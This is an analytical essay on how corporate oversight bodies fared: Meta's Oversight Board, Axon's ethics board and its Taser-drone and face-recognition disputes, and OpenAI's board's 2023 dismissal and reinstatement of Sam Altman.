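The board remained willing to criticise Meta in public. In October 2026 its co-chairs objected after Meta removed an account belonging to No Kings, an American protest movement against Trump, and restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during an election. Meta blamed technical glitches, as Combs (2026) reported in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*.

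The same dispute showed that Meta can call a recommendation "implemented" without providing everything the board asked for. After Brazil's 2022 election, the board asked Meta for a way to measure whether its election work succeeded, including figures it would share. In June 2025, Meta said it had done this by creating a framework with eight parts. Sixteen months later, in the Oversight Board's *Statement On Protecting Election Integrity On Meta's Platforms* (2026), the co-chairs complained that Meta still had no public measures of how well its enforcement worked.

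In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly that year, planned further cuts and might stop paying after 2028. Meta was also referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board. The two sides were negotiating, and one option was for the trust to set up a new body to do similar work for other technology companies.

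In late May, Meta agreed to fund the board through 2028. It also promised to keep referring difficult cases and replying to recommendations, according to co-chair Carozza in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*. The board did not disclose the amount, but heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* put it at $13 million. The trust protects the board from sudden retaliation, but every few years its members need more money from the company they judge. That gives them a reason to be careful, although their statements in September and October suggest the need for funding has not silenced them.

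### Did binding rulings give the advice its weight?

One explanation for this record is that Meta gave the board binding power only where a loss would do the company little harm. Executives seldom care whether one post stays up. In nearly half of the 2024 decisions, Meta had conceded before the board ruled. Trump's account mattered much more, but the executives had asked for that ruling and agreed with the main part of it. Meta's compliance is therefore weak evidence that a company would obey an order to give up a product or policy it wanted.

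The board may affect more posts than it rules on, because moderators could take more care knowing that it might hear a case. This would be an example of anticipated reactions. But the board issues only one decision for every 8,600 appeals, so it is very unlikely to review any one mistake.

A more favourable explanation is that the small rulings made the advice hard to ignore. Each case lets the board question Meta, publish what it learns and tie a general recommendation to a specific mistake. In 2024, for example, the board agreed with Meta that an altered video of President Joe Biden could stay up, so the binding part of its decision changed nothing. But it also recommended labels for altered content, and in May Meta began labelling content made or changed with AI. Over 29 days in October, Facebook users viewed more than 360 million pieces of labelled content. Meta had other reasons to act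 in an election year, when politicians and the public were worried about deepfakes, so the board deserves only part of the credit.

However, two of the board's most important successes came from advisory opinions, which contain no binding ruling. One concerned cross-check, a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review before Meta removed them, which could leave harmful posts up for weeks. Meta agreed to adopt 26 of the board's 32 recommendations at least in part, but refused to say publicly which politicians and businesses the programme covered, according to Engadget's *Meta agrees to change VIP 'cross-check' program*. Meta later told the board that it had cut the time to resolve 90% of these reviews by 96% between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023.

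The other concerned "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", which had led to more removals than any other word. Meta ended its near-total ban on using the word about people it had designated as dangerous. The board's data team then found that, among posts with over 50,000 views, the daily number containing the word rose by 19.5%. The comparison had no control group, and the wars in Gaza and Lebanon may also have changed how often people used the word.

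Binding power can't fully explain these successes. The board also had access to inside information, a public platform and a right to a reply. Axon's board won its concession in 2019 with good information and a public report, though it had no power to bind the company. Meta's board might have attracted less notable members and less attention if its rulings had been optional, but there is no similar board without binding power to compare it with.

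The fact-checking decision is the better test of the board's power over executives, because Zuckerberg clearly wanted the change and the board opposed important parts of it. By then the board had been issuing rulings for four years, and Meta had honoured them all. That record gave its members standing to object, but they had no veto over the policy, and Meta went ahead with the change.

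## 2022 to 2026: Axon proceeds against its board's advice

In June 2022, three years after the face recognition decision, Axon overruled its ethics board's objection to a drone armed with a Taser, the electric-shock weapon for which the company is best known. Most of the board's members resigned within days, and Axon then paused the product. Meta's board, by contrast, kept working after the company overruled it on fact-checking.

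### A year of review and a vote against

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, its plan for a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot and fire remotely. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the review. The board members who later resigned wrote it with staff of the Policing Project, so it gives their side of the dispute, although it also sets out the case for the drone.

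The board spent more than a year on the question. Some members thought certain uses, such as crowd control at protests, did not deserve further discussion, so the board concentrated on the use it found most persuasive. A Taser reaches at most 25 feet, and officers facing an armed person from further away often use a gun. A drone could bring the Taser within range without endangering an officer. American police had shot and killed more than 1,000 people in the previous year, so the drone might save many lives even if it replaced only some such shootings.

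The members designed a small pilot with every safeguard they thought it needed. A person would make each decision to fire, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing complied with the rules. Local legislators would have to authorise the drones first. Police would publish video of each use, and Axon could disable the drones of a force that misused them.

The members also wanted to know whether Tasers reduce violence. Axon paid for a review of the research, which found only three studies of cause and effect. In Chicago, police used force 10% more often after officers received Tasers and used their guns no less often, though incidents fell once Axon changed its training. In a British study, police used force 23% more often on shifts with Taser-carrying officers, but the more aggressive officers may have signed up for Tasers first. In Las Vegas, officers used Tasers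 in place of more serious force, but only in a training exercise where nobody was in danger.

In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot. The minority thought the safeguards justified a trial in a few cities, but the majority doubted that police would follow them. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, officers almost never pay damages themselves, and many who lose their jobs for misconduct find work at another agency. If the pilot succeeded, Axon could sell the drones to agencies much less careful than the ones the board had in mind.

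According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the members were firm about the controls because they knew Axon might go ahead anyway. They had just begun writing a report on their decision, and Axon had agreed to let them publish it.

### Nine resignations

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 21 children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Late the following Tuesday, Barry Friedman, chair of Axon's ethics board, called an emergency online meeting, according to an article republished as *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022). Axon, led by chief executive Rick Smith, was about to announce Taser drones for schools and had given the board very little notice. Friedman later said that he had "begged Rick not to go public" without consulting the board, in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*.

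Axon announced the drones on Thursday 2 June. They would sit in school ceilings, and during a shooting a remote operator would fly one towards the attacker using cameras around the building. Smith told Reddit users that a drone might carry up to four Taser darts and could ram the attacker if the darts failed (Fortune, 2022). Axon expected to have a working demonstration within about a year.

The board had talked only briefly about schools and had never evaluated the idea. It had also warned Axon for years against constant real-time surveillance, which the plan relied on. Many members thought the drones would not work, since mass shooters often wear body armour and a drone can't open a door. Axon later suggested cutting a hole in every door to let the drones through.

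The members immediately objected in public. Before Smith's Reddit session on 3 June, the EFF (2022) was urging people to ask him why his own board had condemned the project. Smith said he was going ahead. He told the Associated Press that he had gone public partly because he was "catastrophically disappointed" in the Uvalde police, who waited more than an hour before confronting the gunman, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

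Nine members resigned on Monday 6 June. They wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. This time Axon had also broken its promise to consult them, and they had "lost faith" in the company. Only eight members had voted against the pilot in May, so at least one of the nine who resigned must have supported it, which suggests that the broken promise mattered as much as the drone.

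The board almost certainly had twelve members. The former members' own report gives that number, and it matches the vote of eight against and four in favour. A press release that day, the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), put the number at thirteen.

Axon announced the same day that it was pausing the project. Smith said he had meant to "initiate a conversation", and called it unfortunate that members had left before Axon could address their technical questions. But the board had been raising questions about Taser drones for a year. Friedman asked why Axon could not wait, when its best estimate was that the drone was a couple of years away.

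### What advice and resignation each achieved

The board's advice did not stop Smith once he had made up his mind. He went ahead despite a year of discussion, a clear vote and a personal plea from the chair. Several days of public criticism did not stop him either. He paused the project only when most of the board resigned, which is good evidence that the resignations caused the pause. But they also brought more bad publicity, so we can't fully separate the two effects. Axon also gave up little by pausing, as with the face recognition halt in 2019, because it had no drone to sell.

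The board's advice had worked better on other products. The resigning members said it had led Axon to withdraw a software tool that collected data from social media. It isn't clear how much Axon's executives had wanted that tool, so this success may be weak evidence of what advice can do against a determined chief executive.

Members can carry out a threat to resign only once, and those who leave lose their view of the company's plans and their right to comment on them. Axon's board disbanded soon after the nine left. Their non-disclosure agreements still applied, so their report in January 2023 could discuss only what Axon had already made public. Resignation also works best when many members leave together, since a company can easily replace one. Even then, the company can choose more agreeable successors.

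### The new council and the drone maker

In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. Axon says the council is independent and advises on "a limited number of products per year". But an Axon executive vice president leads it, whereas Friedman, a law professor, chaired the old board. In 2023 The Markup found no public reports by the council and no copy of its operating principles on Axon's website. The old board's reports were no longer there either.

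The council may still influence Axon in private, but outsiders have little chance of finding out. Axon declined to let The Markup interview the council's members and did not directly answer whether they were advising on the drones. A council that publishes nothing also lacks the old board's main leverage, which was that the public would know when Axon ignored its advice.

The drone project continued at a slower pace. By January 2023 Smith was meeting teachers and policymakers to win support for it. In July Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which can distract people with a noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. The purchase does not prove that Axon was building a Taser drone, and in September the company said the idea was at an early stage, with nothing for sale.

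A spokesperson added that interest was highest in "areas of public safety" where the drone could save the lives of officers and the public. This sounds closer to the police use that the board had voted down than to drones in school ceilings. The resignations may have ended the school plan, but Axon did not give up the weapon.

Some shareholders also tried to stop the project. The Jubitz Family Foundation, which promotes nonviolence, proposed ending it and complained that Smith had not committed to heeding the new council. Axon replied that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal shootings. It did not share the analysis behind that figure when The Markup asked about it.

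### Face recognition returns in Edmonton

Axon ended its pause on face recognition on 2 December 2025, when it announced a trial with the police in Edmonton, Canada. The next day up to 50 officers began wearing cameras linked to face recognition software. The police had a watch list of 6,341 people they had flagged for reasons such as violence or escape risk. A second list added 724 people with serious criminal warrants, according to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*.

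The software compared faces with these lists only when officers had switched their cameras to active recording, for example while answering a call. The officers received no alerts, which removed a danger the ethics board had raised in 2019, that false alerts could reach officers on patrol. Colleagues trained in face recognition checked the possible matches later, and the police said they would delete images that matched nobody, as The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras* reported.

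Smith argued that the reasons for the pause had weakened because the technology was much more accurate, the rules for its use were clearer, and police still wanted it. Axon had continued its laboratory research and now needed to test the software outdoors. It would set the system to avoid naming the wrong person, even if that meant missing some people on the list. Smith also cited a survey in which 78% of American adults thought that face recognition could help find missing people, though this does not show that they wanted it on police cameras.

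Smith's strongest point is that the board's 2019 advice was conditional on accuracy, which can change a lot in six years. A trial on real cameras in a Canadian winter can also test the technology under realistic conditions, which board members had found missing from suppliers' figures. Axon also kept to the wording of its 2019 promise, which covered only sales and set no end date.

However, the board had also required the technology to work equally well for everyone, and Axon did not show that it did. The company told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle can still reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people. It would not name the software's supplier. According to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*, documents obtained by the Canadian broadcaster CBC later showed that the supplier was the Israeli company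 Corsight AI. Essex Police in England had temporarily stopped using Corsight's software after an initial assessment warned of possible demographic bias.

Small differences in accuracy matter a lot with a watch list of this size. Edmonton has just over a million people, so if everyone on the lists lives there, about 7 in every 1,000 residents are on them. If the cameras scan 1,000 residents at random and the software wrongly flags 1% of those not on the lists, it produces about ten false matches and at most seven true ones. At 0.1%, it produces about one false match. Officers who are answering calls probably meet listed people more often than this, which would raise the share of matches that are correct. But outsiders can't judge whether the system is good enough without its error rates.

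Friedman wanted Axon to publish its evaluations for this reason. He told the Associated Press that a pilot was "a great idea" in principle, but this one lacked transparency and accountability. He also thought local legislators should debate the technology before police use it, and neither the police nor a supplier should make the decision alone. The 2019 board had asked for the same kind of democratic approval.

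The Edmonton Police Commission, the public body that oversees the force, reviewed the project in September 2025 and did not object, because it was only a test. But Alberta's information and privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, said the police needed her approval before they could start. She received their privacy assessment on the day they announced the trial.

The police replied that the regulations required them only to submit the assessment. In effect, they said McLeod had a right to be consulted, while she believed they needed her approval. "There is no exception in the act for pilots," she said, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. She also warned that the trial might end before she finished her review.

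McLeod was still reviewing the project in April 2026, months after the trial was due to end in December (Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines*, 2026). A fault had stopped the software from matching faces for a week, and the police had asked for three more weeks in January. It is unclear whether they got the extra time. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argued that the trial had no legal basis and called it probably the riskiest programme of its kind she had seen in Canada (Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams*, 2026). The commission's chair, Ben Henderson, disagreed about the law and expected the police to report on the trial before taking any further action.

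Axon did not list face recognition among the features of its next camera, the Body 5, which it announced in October 2026. But the camera has far more processing power for AI features, including ones Axon has yet to develop, so the company could add face recognition later. In the same announcement, Axon (2026) again described its advisory council as independent. Smith had said that the Edmonton trial drew on "insights" from the council, but he had not said whether its members supported the trial.

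### Would a veto have changed either outcome?

With a veto, the board would have blocked the police pilot in May 2022. It could have stopped the school drones only if the veto covered development as well as product launches, because the drones were still years from launch. Axon would have been less willing to grant that broader veto.

Axon could also have dissolved the board, which it had created and whose members it paid. This would have been embarrassing, but probably no more so than nine resignations, which led only to a pause. A veto would have lasted only if Axon could not easily remove the people who held it. Meta, for example, funds its Oversight Board through a trust and cannot take the money back. With similar protection, Axon's board members could have stayed after June 2022 and decided when the pause would end.

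A protected veto might have made more difference to face recognition. If Axon had needed the board's consent to resume, the members could have refused until they saw error rates for different groups of people. This is the exception Aghion and Tirole describe, in which an overseer who knows little can still insist on evidence. The board might then have agreed to a trial in which officers received no alerts, since four members had been willing to test an armed drone and Friedman did not oppose pilots in general. The veto would probably have led to a later trial with published results, rather than no trial.

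But a veto might also have made Axon more secretive. The company told the board about ION more than a year before the vote, when the weapon was still an idea, and it might have waited longer if the board could have blocked the project. Ryan Calo, a law professor who was one of the nine, told The Markup that ethics needs law as a "backstop". Edmonton had a privacy law and a commissioner to apply it, but the police began the trial before she had reviewed it.

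## November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman and is reversed

Axon's ethics board could only advise the company and, when that failed, resign. OpenAI's directors had the power to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. They dismissed him on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed the following Tuesday to take him back.

### The powers of the nonprofit board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they needed far more money for research, so they created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment but capped investors' returns. According to TIME, early backers could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

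The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and no investor had a seat on the board. Microsoft had invested $13 billion and held 49% of the subsidiary, but it had no more say over the board than any other investor. Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that shareholders can usually vote directors out, but OpenAI's investors could not. Under its charter, the company's primary duty was to humanity. The directors could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's consent.

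OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Three ran the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president, who also chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent and held no shares in OpenAI. They were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. McCauley and Toner had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

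The independent directors needed a fourth vote to remove Altman, and Sutskever was willing to provide it. In sworn testimony in October 2025, published in part as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He said this became feasible only after several directors left in quick succession and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam". One of those who left was Shivon Zilis, who stepped down when Elon Musk, with whom she had children, started a rival AI company. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman throughout that year, but it lacked a majority willing to consider it.

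### What the directors say Altman did

Much of the evidence about the directors' reasons comes from the trial of Musk v. Altman in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it $38 million, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable mission. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The court therefore never ruled on whether Altman had misled the board.

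When the directors dismissed Altman, OpenAI (2023) announced only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, which had made it harder for them to do their job. In May 2024, Toner said on The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024) that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright.

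According to Toner, the board had no warning of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter. She presumably meant the independent directors, since the other three ran the company that made it. She also said that Altman didn't tell the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company, and that he gave the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

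In the autumn of 2023, Toner co-wrote a research paper that seemed critical of OpenAI and kinder to its competitor Anthropic. In her last example, she said Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Sutskever testified that he had found the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director and had at one point supported her removal. If Toner had left, the majority against Altman would have shrunk from 4–2 to 3–2.

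Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, gave more detail about the safety processes in a book excerpt summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Hagey put the startup fund at $175 million, and Altman said he did not benefit from it.

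These complaints are an example of the problem in Aghion and Tirole's model, where the person with the right to decide depends on someone else for information. Toner called the chief executive the board's "main conduit" to the company, so if the directors could not believe him, they could not supervise anything else. She acknowledged that Altman had an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident, but said the four directors lost trust in him because there were so many incidents.

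Two senior executives strengthened the independent directors' case in October 2023. Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, described their experiences with Altman and supplied screenshots. Sutskever then wrote a 52-page memo at the directors' request, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it only to the three independent directors, by disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he heard about them.

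Sutskever had checked very little of the memo, which was a serious weakness. Most of the screenshots came from Murati, as did an allegation that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out of an earlier job for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from another executive. Sutskever suggested in the memo that the directors speak to certain colleagues, but he did not know whether they had. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

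Murati gave firsthand testimony on one point, that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Sutskever's memo apparently made the same allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, although he conceded that he did not know whether the safety board had reviewed it.

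Toner and McCauley repeated their general case at the trial. Toner said that "a pattern of behavior", including resisting the board's oversight, had led to the dismissal, rather than any single incident (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley said that the directors "had real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. They were also hearing that others at the company had begun to copy his dishonesty, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

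Altman denied all this. He testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about what he called "misunderstandings". He said he and the directors had a big difference of opinion and stopped trusting one another. Under cross-examination, he refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying.

All of these witnesses had a personal stake. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, Altman was defending his reputation and his job, and Sutskever and Murati now run competing AI companies. But Sutskever also owned about $7 billion of OpenAI shares, which gave him a strong reason not to damage the company's chief executive. Altman probably gave his colleagues or directors inaccurate information more than once, although the four accounts are not fully independent, because the directors relied on Sutskever and he relied on Murati. It is harder to tell whether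 Altman meant to mislead anyone.

### From the dismissal to the new chief executive

On Thursday 16 November, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). They had told almost nobody except their lawyers. Toner later explained that they expected Altman to do everything in his power to undermine the board if he had any warning. Even Brockman, the board's chair, did not know about the meeting.

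Altman learned on a video call at noon on Friday that he had lost his job. The announcement followed within minutes. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard about it one minute before the public did, according to an Axios report that Confino cited. A person familiar with Nadella's thinking told TIME that he was "livid". Microsoft's share price fell sharply just before the market closed.

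The directors expected "a seamless transition". They removed Brockman from the board but announced that he would stay on as president and report to the new chief executive. Brockman resigned that day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people left within hours, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. McCauley testified that she and other directors soon heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

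The directors were reluctant to explain Altman's firing even to the company's executives. Murati and her fellow executives set a half-hour deadline during one meeting: unless the directors justified the dismissal or stepped down, the whole executive team would quit. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told employees in a memo that the board was not accusing Altman of malfeasance and had fired him because of a "breakdown in communication".

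Executives also warned the directors that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, which would defeat its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme cases in which that was true, but he was certain that this was not one of them.

That weekend the directors also spoke to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea and remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", especially Toner. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner publicly denied this and said she had not arranged the call. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once.

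By Saturday night, dozens of employees and several executives were posting heart emojis on X in support of Altman. Murati, whom the directors had appointed two days earlier, spent Sunday trying to bring him back. She exchanged 78 text messages with him between early Sunday evening and Monday morning. Altman told her that he and Nadella had rejected an arrangement for his return that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to.

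Murati texted him at about half past two on Monday morning that things were going "very bad". The directors had explained their reasons to her and would not let Altman join the meeting. They wanted a new chief executive that night and chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming company Twitch. They also said in a statement that they stood by their decision because Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company.

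Toner criticised Murati's part in this at the trial. Murati had helped to persuade the directors, but after the dismissal she showed no interest in telling her staff that she had. She had told the directors that she would serve as interim chief executive only if they could "legitimize" the decision. According to Field, Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which side would win and didn't realise that her own support would have done much to make the decision legitimate. Murati testified that her complaints about Altman had been "completely management related".

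### The offer from Microsoft and the employee letter

Within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had finished the legal work for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman, Brockman and many of their colleagues, according to The American Bazaar. On Monday 20 November, Nadella announced that Microsoft was hiring Altman and would welcome anyone else who wanted to leave OpenAI. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella later testified he had offered to pay up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft. That was more than twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI.

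The same day, OpenAI's employees sent the directors a letter threatening to quit and join the Microsoft subsidiary unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Murati was the first to sign. By Monday evening, more than 700 of roughly 750 employees had signed. Field puts the later count at more than 750, so the total staff must have been slightly larger than the early reports suggested.

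The letter criticized how the board had dismissed Altman and its decision, two days later, to replace Murati. While it was being prepared, Murati had told Altman that sending it "wouldn't matter" because the directors didn't care if everyone quit.

Sutskever signed it too. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way about the dismissal, and he had avoided the internet for most of the weekend. He did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to hire OpenAI's staff, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). On Monday he wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. He explained in court that unless he changed sides, "the company would be destroyed" (quoted in Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*).

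Sutskever's signature did not reverse the vote. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and the three independent directors still outnumbered him. But they had lost the only director who worked at OpenAI and could defend the decision there as a colleague. Early that morning, Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer that the directors were close to resigning because Sutskever had signed.

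Shear, the directors' own choice of chief executive, then threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account of the five days. Shear's tenure ended on Tuesday 21 November, when the board agreed to rehire Altman.

### What staff, Microsoft and other investors could withhold

The employees could withhold their work, and OpenAI, whose main assets were its models and the people who knew how to build them, could not have replaced nearly all its staff at once. The employees also stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed, because that would probably have ended a share sale under discussion that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Toner said that some employees were about to make large sums from the sale. At that price, a 0.01% stake was worth $8.6 million.

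The employees signed for different reasons, so the letter doesn't measure how many of them liked Altman. Toner thought some wanted the money, while others cared about their team or their work and believed the company would end unless he returned. She also said people who had bad experiences with him were afraid to speak up in case he came back and retaliated. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft. She expected Microsoft to care even less about safety, according to a news report reposted by SarkariForms.

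Microsoft could withhold the computing power that OpenAI needed to train its models and run ChatGPT. Altman had said earlier in 2023 that Microsoft could control OpenAI only by unplugging the servers it rented to the company, but that he expected it to honour its contract. Microsoft could also offer or refuse money, and it held a licence to OpenAI's technology. Nadella testified that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI gave it rights to the company's intellectual property but no control over the company, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026). With those rights and most of OpenAI's staff, Microsoft could have continued much of OpenAI's work without the nonprofit board.

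Microsoft also had a great deal to lose, because it had built OpenAI's models into its own products and had to reassure customers that the service would continue. Nadella had already worried about this dependence in a 2022 email quoted in WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He complained that Microsoft would lose $4 billion on the partnership the following year and wrote that spending so much without "control of destiny" made no sense. According to Courthouse News, he told the court that in November 2023 he also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

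The other investors, including the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz and Tiger Global, had less leverage over the board. They could refuse to put in more money, although some may have had contracts that committed them to further payments. They could also back a new company led by Altman. Over the weekend, some considered writing down their OpenAI shares to zero, according to a person who spoke to TIME. This would have made it harder for OpenAI to raise money, but it would also have meant admitting that their own investment might be worthless.

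OpenAI's 2 million customers could also leave, and some businesses began looking at competing models such as Meta's Llama. The head of one start-up told TIME that his company was unsure whether to stay and wanted Microsoft to say that everything was stable.

The directors still had the legal authority that all these groups needed. Nobody could vote them out, so Altman could return only if they agreed. This gave them some bargaining power even after almost the entire staff had turned against them.

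### The settlement

Altman testified that he was angry and at first did not want to go back. He then decided to return on certain conditions, according to Piedmont Exedra. One was that the old board be replaced by a stable new one that "would work with me".

Microsoft joined the discussion about who should replace the directors. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he and his colleagues had considered 14 possible board members, objected to at least two and discussed one who later joined. He described these as suggestions and denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. Microsoft had no right to choose a director, but the directors were negotiating with a company that was ready to hire OpenAI's staff.

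The settlement gave Altman most of what he wanted. The table shows what happened to the six members of the old board.

| Director | Part in the dismissal | Position after the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Lost his job and his board seat | Chief executive, with no board seat |
| Greg Brockman | Lost his board seat, then resigned as president | President, with no board seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Voted for it, then changed sides | Left the board |
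| Adam D'Angelo | Voted for it | Stayed on the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Voted for it | Left the board |
| Helen Toner | Voted for it | Left the board |

Bret Taylor, a technology executive who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo on the board. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman formally returned on 29 November and announced the same day that Sutskever would no longer be a director.

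The departing directors won two concessions. Altman came back without a board seat, and the new board would commission an outside investigation into what had happened. Toner later pointed out that OpenAI's staff had heard of only two possibilities: either Altman would return immediately, with no accountability and a new board of his choosing, or the company would be destroyed. The settlement differed from both because one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed on the board and Altman had to await the result of the investigation.

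### The investigation

Taylor and Summers oversaw the inquiry and chose the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out, as OpenAI (2023) announced on 8 December. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings, but not the full report.

WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust and that the board's public statement of 17 November had described its reasons accurately. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024), Taylor said the review had found that the directors acted in good faith.

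The lawyers were more critical of the process. They found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to the board's concerns. The directors had expected his dismissal to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever later agreed that the process was rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience and poor legal advice.

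WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. This seems to conflict with Toner's complaint that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes. Both can be true if the directors objected to what Altman told them about the checks on a model but had not concluded that any particular product was dangerous. Outsiders can't test this reading because OpenAI has not released the report.

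The investigation's conclusions call for some caution because Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. If they had found against him, they might have set off the same crisis again. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but said he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

After reviewing the findings, the board declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman. It elected three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. It also returned Altman to the board, less than four months after the old board had removed him from it, created an anonymous whistleblower hotline, and strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy.

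## Why the dismissal failed: the competing explanations

People still disagree about why OpenAI's board could not make Altman's dismissal last. Some say the board had no allies. Others say it handled the dismissal badly, could not prove its case, or should have used a milder power. A few think the board gained more from the crisis than first appeared. The answer matters when designing an oversight body, because a board that mishandles a dismissal needs better advice, but one without allies needs a different structure.

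### A board without allies

While the staff letter was still collecting signatures, Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* attributed the failure to a lack of support among ordinary employees. It also pointed to the board's weak position with investors. OpenAI had advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", which in principle left the directors free to ignore them. But the company always needed another investment, which gave Microsoft practical leverage.

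Altman brought in that money. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 about Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, recounts how he began courting Microsoft in 2018. OpenAI's game-playing AI and robotic hand did not impress Bill Gates, who wanted a research assistant that could understand books, so the researchers decided to train a larger language model to win him over. The independent directors were much more distant from the company's daily work. Sutskever testified that he saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met.

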